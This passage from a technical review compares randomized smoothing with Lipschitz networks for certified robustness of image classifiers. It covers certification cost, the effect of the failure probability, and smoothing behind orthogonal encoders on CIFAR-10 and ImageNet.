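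The method beats earlier ways of adapting the noise at most radii, but its certified accuracy at radii 1 and 2 falls between the results for fixed noise levels of 0.5 and 1. After fine-tuning, it certifies 48.0% of ImageNet images at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2, compared with 52.4% and 0% for the fixed level of 0.5, and 37.4% and 24.0% for the fixed level of 1. Certification also takes about 60% longer.

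### The cost of certifying 10,000 images

Brau and colleagues describe a single forward pass as the least computation currently known to provide a robustness guarantee. The table estimates how long each approach takes to certify 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The times in the first three rows are based on Levine and Feizi's measurements on an RTX 2080 Ti, where one run of their network took about 0.13 milliseconds. The times in the last two rows are based on Sun and colleagues' measurements on a newer RTX 4090.

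| Approach | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass per image | 10,000 | 1.3 seconds |
| Splitting noise, 3,091 votes | 31 million | 68 minutes |
| Uniform noise, 100,064 copies | 1 billion | 37 hours |
| Diffusion denoising, 10,000 copies | 100 million | 39 hours |
| Diffusion denoising, 100,000 copies | 1 billion | 16 days |

The first row assumes that a Lipschitz network runs as fast as an ordinary one. The measured times for ℓ∞-distance networks (1.7 seconds) and SortNet (8 seconds) are close to that estimate. Diffusion denoising takes ten times as long per copy as the smaller network, even on the newer card, so recent papers usually use 10,000 copies instead of 100,000.

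Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image, which would add up to 64 days for the full validation set. LiResNet certifies the whole set in under a minute. LipNeXt has more than twice as many parameters as the denoiser and classifier of Sun and colleagues, but it processes each image once instead of 10,000 times.

Training partly offsets this advantage. Smoothing can use models that others have already trained, while the largest LipNeXt needs about five days on eight H100 cards for each radius, or 40 days on one card. At 110 seconds per image, smoothing could certify about 31,000 ImageNet images in that time. The two figures come from different hardware, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Smoothing takes less computing for a research group certifying a few hundred images, but a service that certifies every incoming image would soon use more computing for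 sampling than for training.

### Whether a 0.1% failure rate matters

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, which need an absolute guarantee. They add that lowering the rate requires significantly more noisy copies. Whether a 0.1% rate is unacceptable depends on the application, but the binomial bound shows that the claim about noisy copies is only partly true.

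When the vote is unanimous, the number of copies needed to certify a given radius grows in proportion to log(1/α), where α is the failure probability. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore doubles the number of copies, and lowering it to one in a billion triples it. If the number of copies stays the same, lowering α shrinks the radius slightly.

| Failure probability | 10,000 copies, all agree | 100,000 copies, all agree | 100,000 copies, 99% agree |
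|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.20σ | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
| One in a million | 2.99σ | 3.64σ | 2.27σ |
| One in a billion | 2.87σ | 3.53σ | 2.26σ |

The effect on benchmark results should be small too. To certify radius 1 at σ = 0.5 with 10,000 copies, an image needs 98.2% of the votes at a failure probability of one in a thousand, and 98.6% at one in a billion. Only images whose vote share falls between these two figures would lose their certificates. Sun and colleagues must divide the failure probability between their two smoothed classifiers, and they likewise found that this hardly affected the radius.

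A low failure probability is also useful because the radius formula that uses the top two vote shares requires bounds for several classes at once. The simplest valid method divides α by the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this lowers α from one in a thousand to one in a million, which shrinks the radius from a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies by about 6%. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reduces this loss by grouping classes, typically dividing α by only three to five.

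The failure probability can also be higher than the risk of an adversarial example within the certified radius. A failure means that the sample made the vote share look higher than it is, so the radius may be slightly too large but may still contain no adversarial example.

In randomized smoothing, the bound α on the probability of a false certificate applies to a single certificate with fresh noise. Someone who can repeatedly request certificates for the same image and keep the most favourable one is more likely to end up with a false one. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 700 attempts would give an even chance of at least one false certificate, and at one in a billion it would take about 700 million. An attacker who can predict the noise could instead search for images on which that sample is misleading, and a smaller α gives no firm protection against this.

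For most uses, a 0.1% failure rate is a weak reason to reject smoothing, because tripling the number of copies lowers it to one in a billion. At that rate, programming and rounding errors, which also affect deterministic certificates, are probably a greater risk. A stronger objection is that smoothing needs thousands of runs per image, even at a 0.1% failure rate.

### Smoothing behind an orthogonal encoder

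Most of the computation in randomized smoothing comes from running the whole network on every noisy copy of the image. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) describes a way to avoid part of this computation by adding the noise in the middle of the network. The encoder, the first part of the network, uses orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort and runs once per image. Only the remaining layers run on the noisy copies of its output.

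Gaussian smoothing certifies a radius R for the encoder's output. Since the encoder is 1-Lipschitz, changing the image by less than R moves this output by less than R, so the same radius holds for the image. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant were L, the radius would be R/L. Increasing L would not help, because it has the same effect as multiplying the image by L before a 1-Lipschitz encoder.

Despite its name, the encoder is not exactly orthogonal, because its skip connections compute a weighted average of a layer's input and output, a·f(x) + (1 − a)·x. For example, if f(x) = −x and a = ½, the result is always zero. The average is still 1-Lipschitz, which is all the certificate requires.

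Zeng and colleagues varied the size of the encoder in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results at σ = 0.5. Misclassified images count as zero in the average radius.

| Layers in the encoder | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.564 | 68.2 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 68.9 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 0.561 | 68.1 | 9.6 |
| 9 | 0.533 | 66.7 | 7.8 |
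| 13 | 0.485 | 62.1 | 5.8 |

With five layers in the encoder, certification takes 24% less time and the average radius barely changes. With 13 layers, it takes less than half the time, but the average radius falls by 14%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because deep orthogonal networks are harder to train and less expressive. The encoder's output has more values than the image, so the time saved comes entirely from running fewer layers on the noisy copies.

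On ImageNet at σ = 1, the hybrid reduced the time per image from about 88 to 47 seconds. However, the accuracies in that experiment are hard to believe. Zeng and colleagues list 69.2% for ordinary smoothing, while Cohen and colleagues measured 44% at the same noise level. Zeng and colleagues also report that the hybrid reduced the average radius by 14% at σ = 0.25, but the values in their table give 19%.

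The hybrid still needs many noisy copies, and its guarantee remains probabilistic. It only halves the time, whereas splitting noise is about 30 times faster than sampling in ℓ1. The grid method of Kao and colleagues also applies smoothing after a Lipschitz encoder, but without sampling.

Sun and colleagues propose another combination for future work, in which a smoothed classifier chooses which of several networks handles each image. Some of those networks could have deterministic certificates. The certified radius would be the smaller of the radius for the choice of network and the radius for the chosen network. Such a system might combine a Lipschitz network's accuracy at small radii with smoothing's accuracy at larger ones, but every certificate would need thousands of noisy copies of the image for the choice of network and would hold only with high probability.
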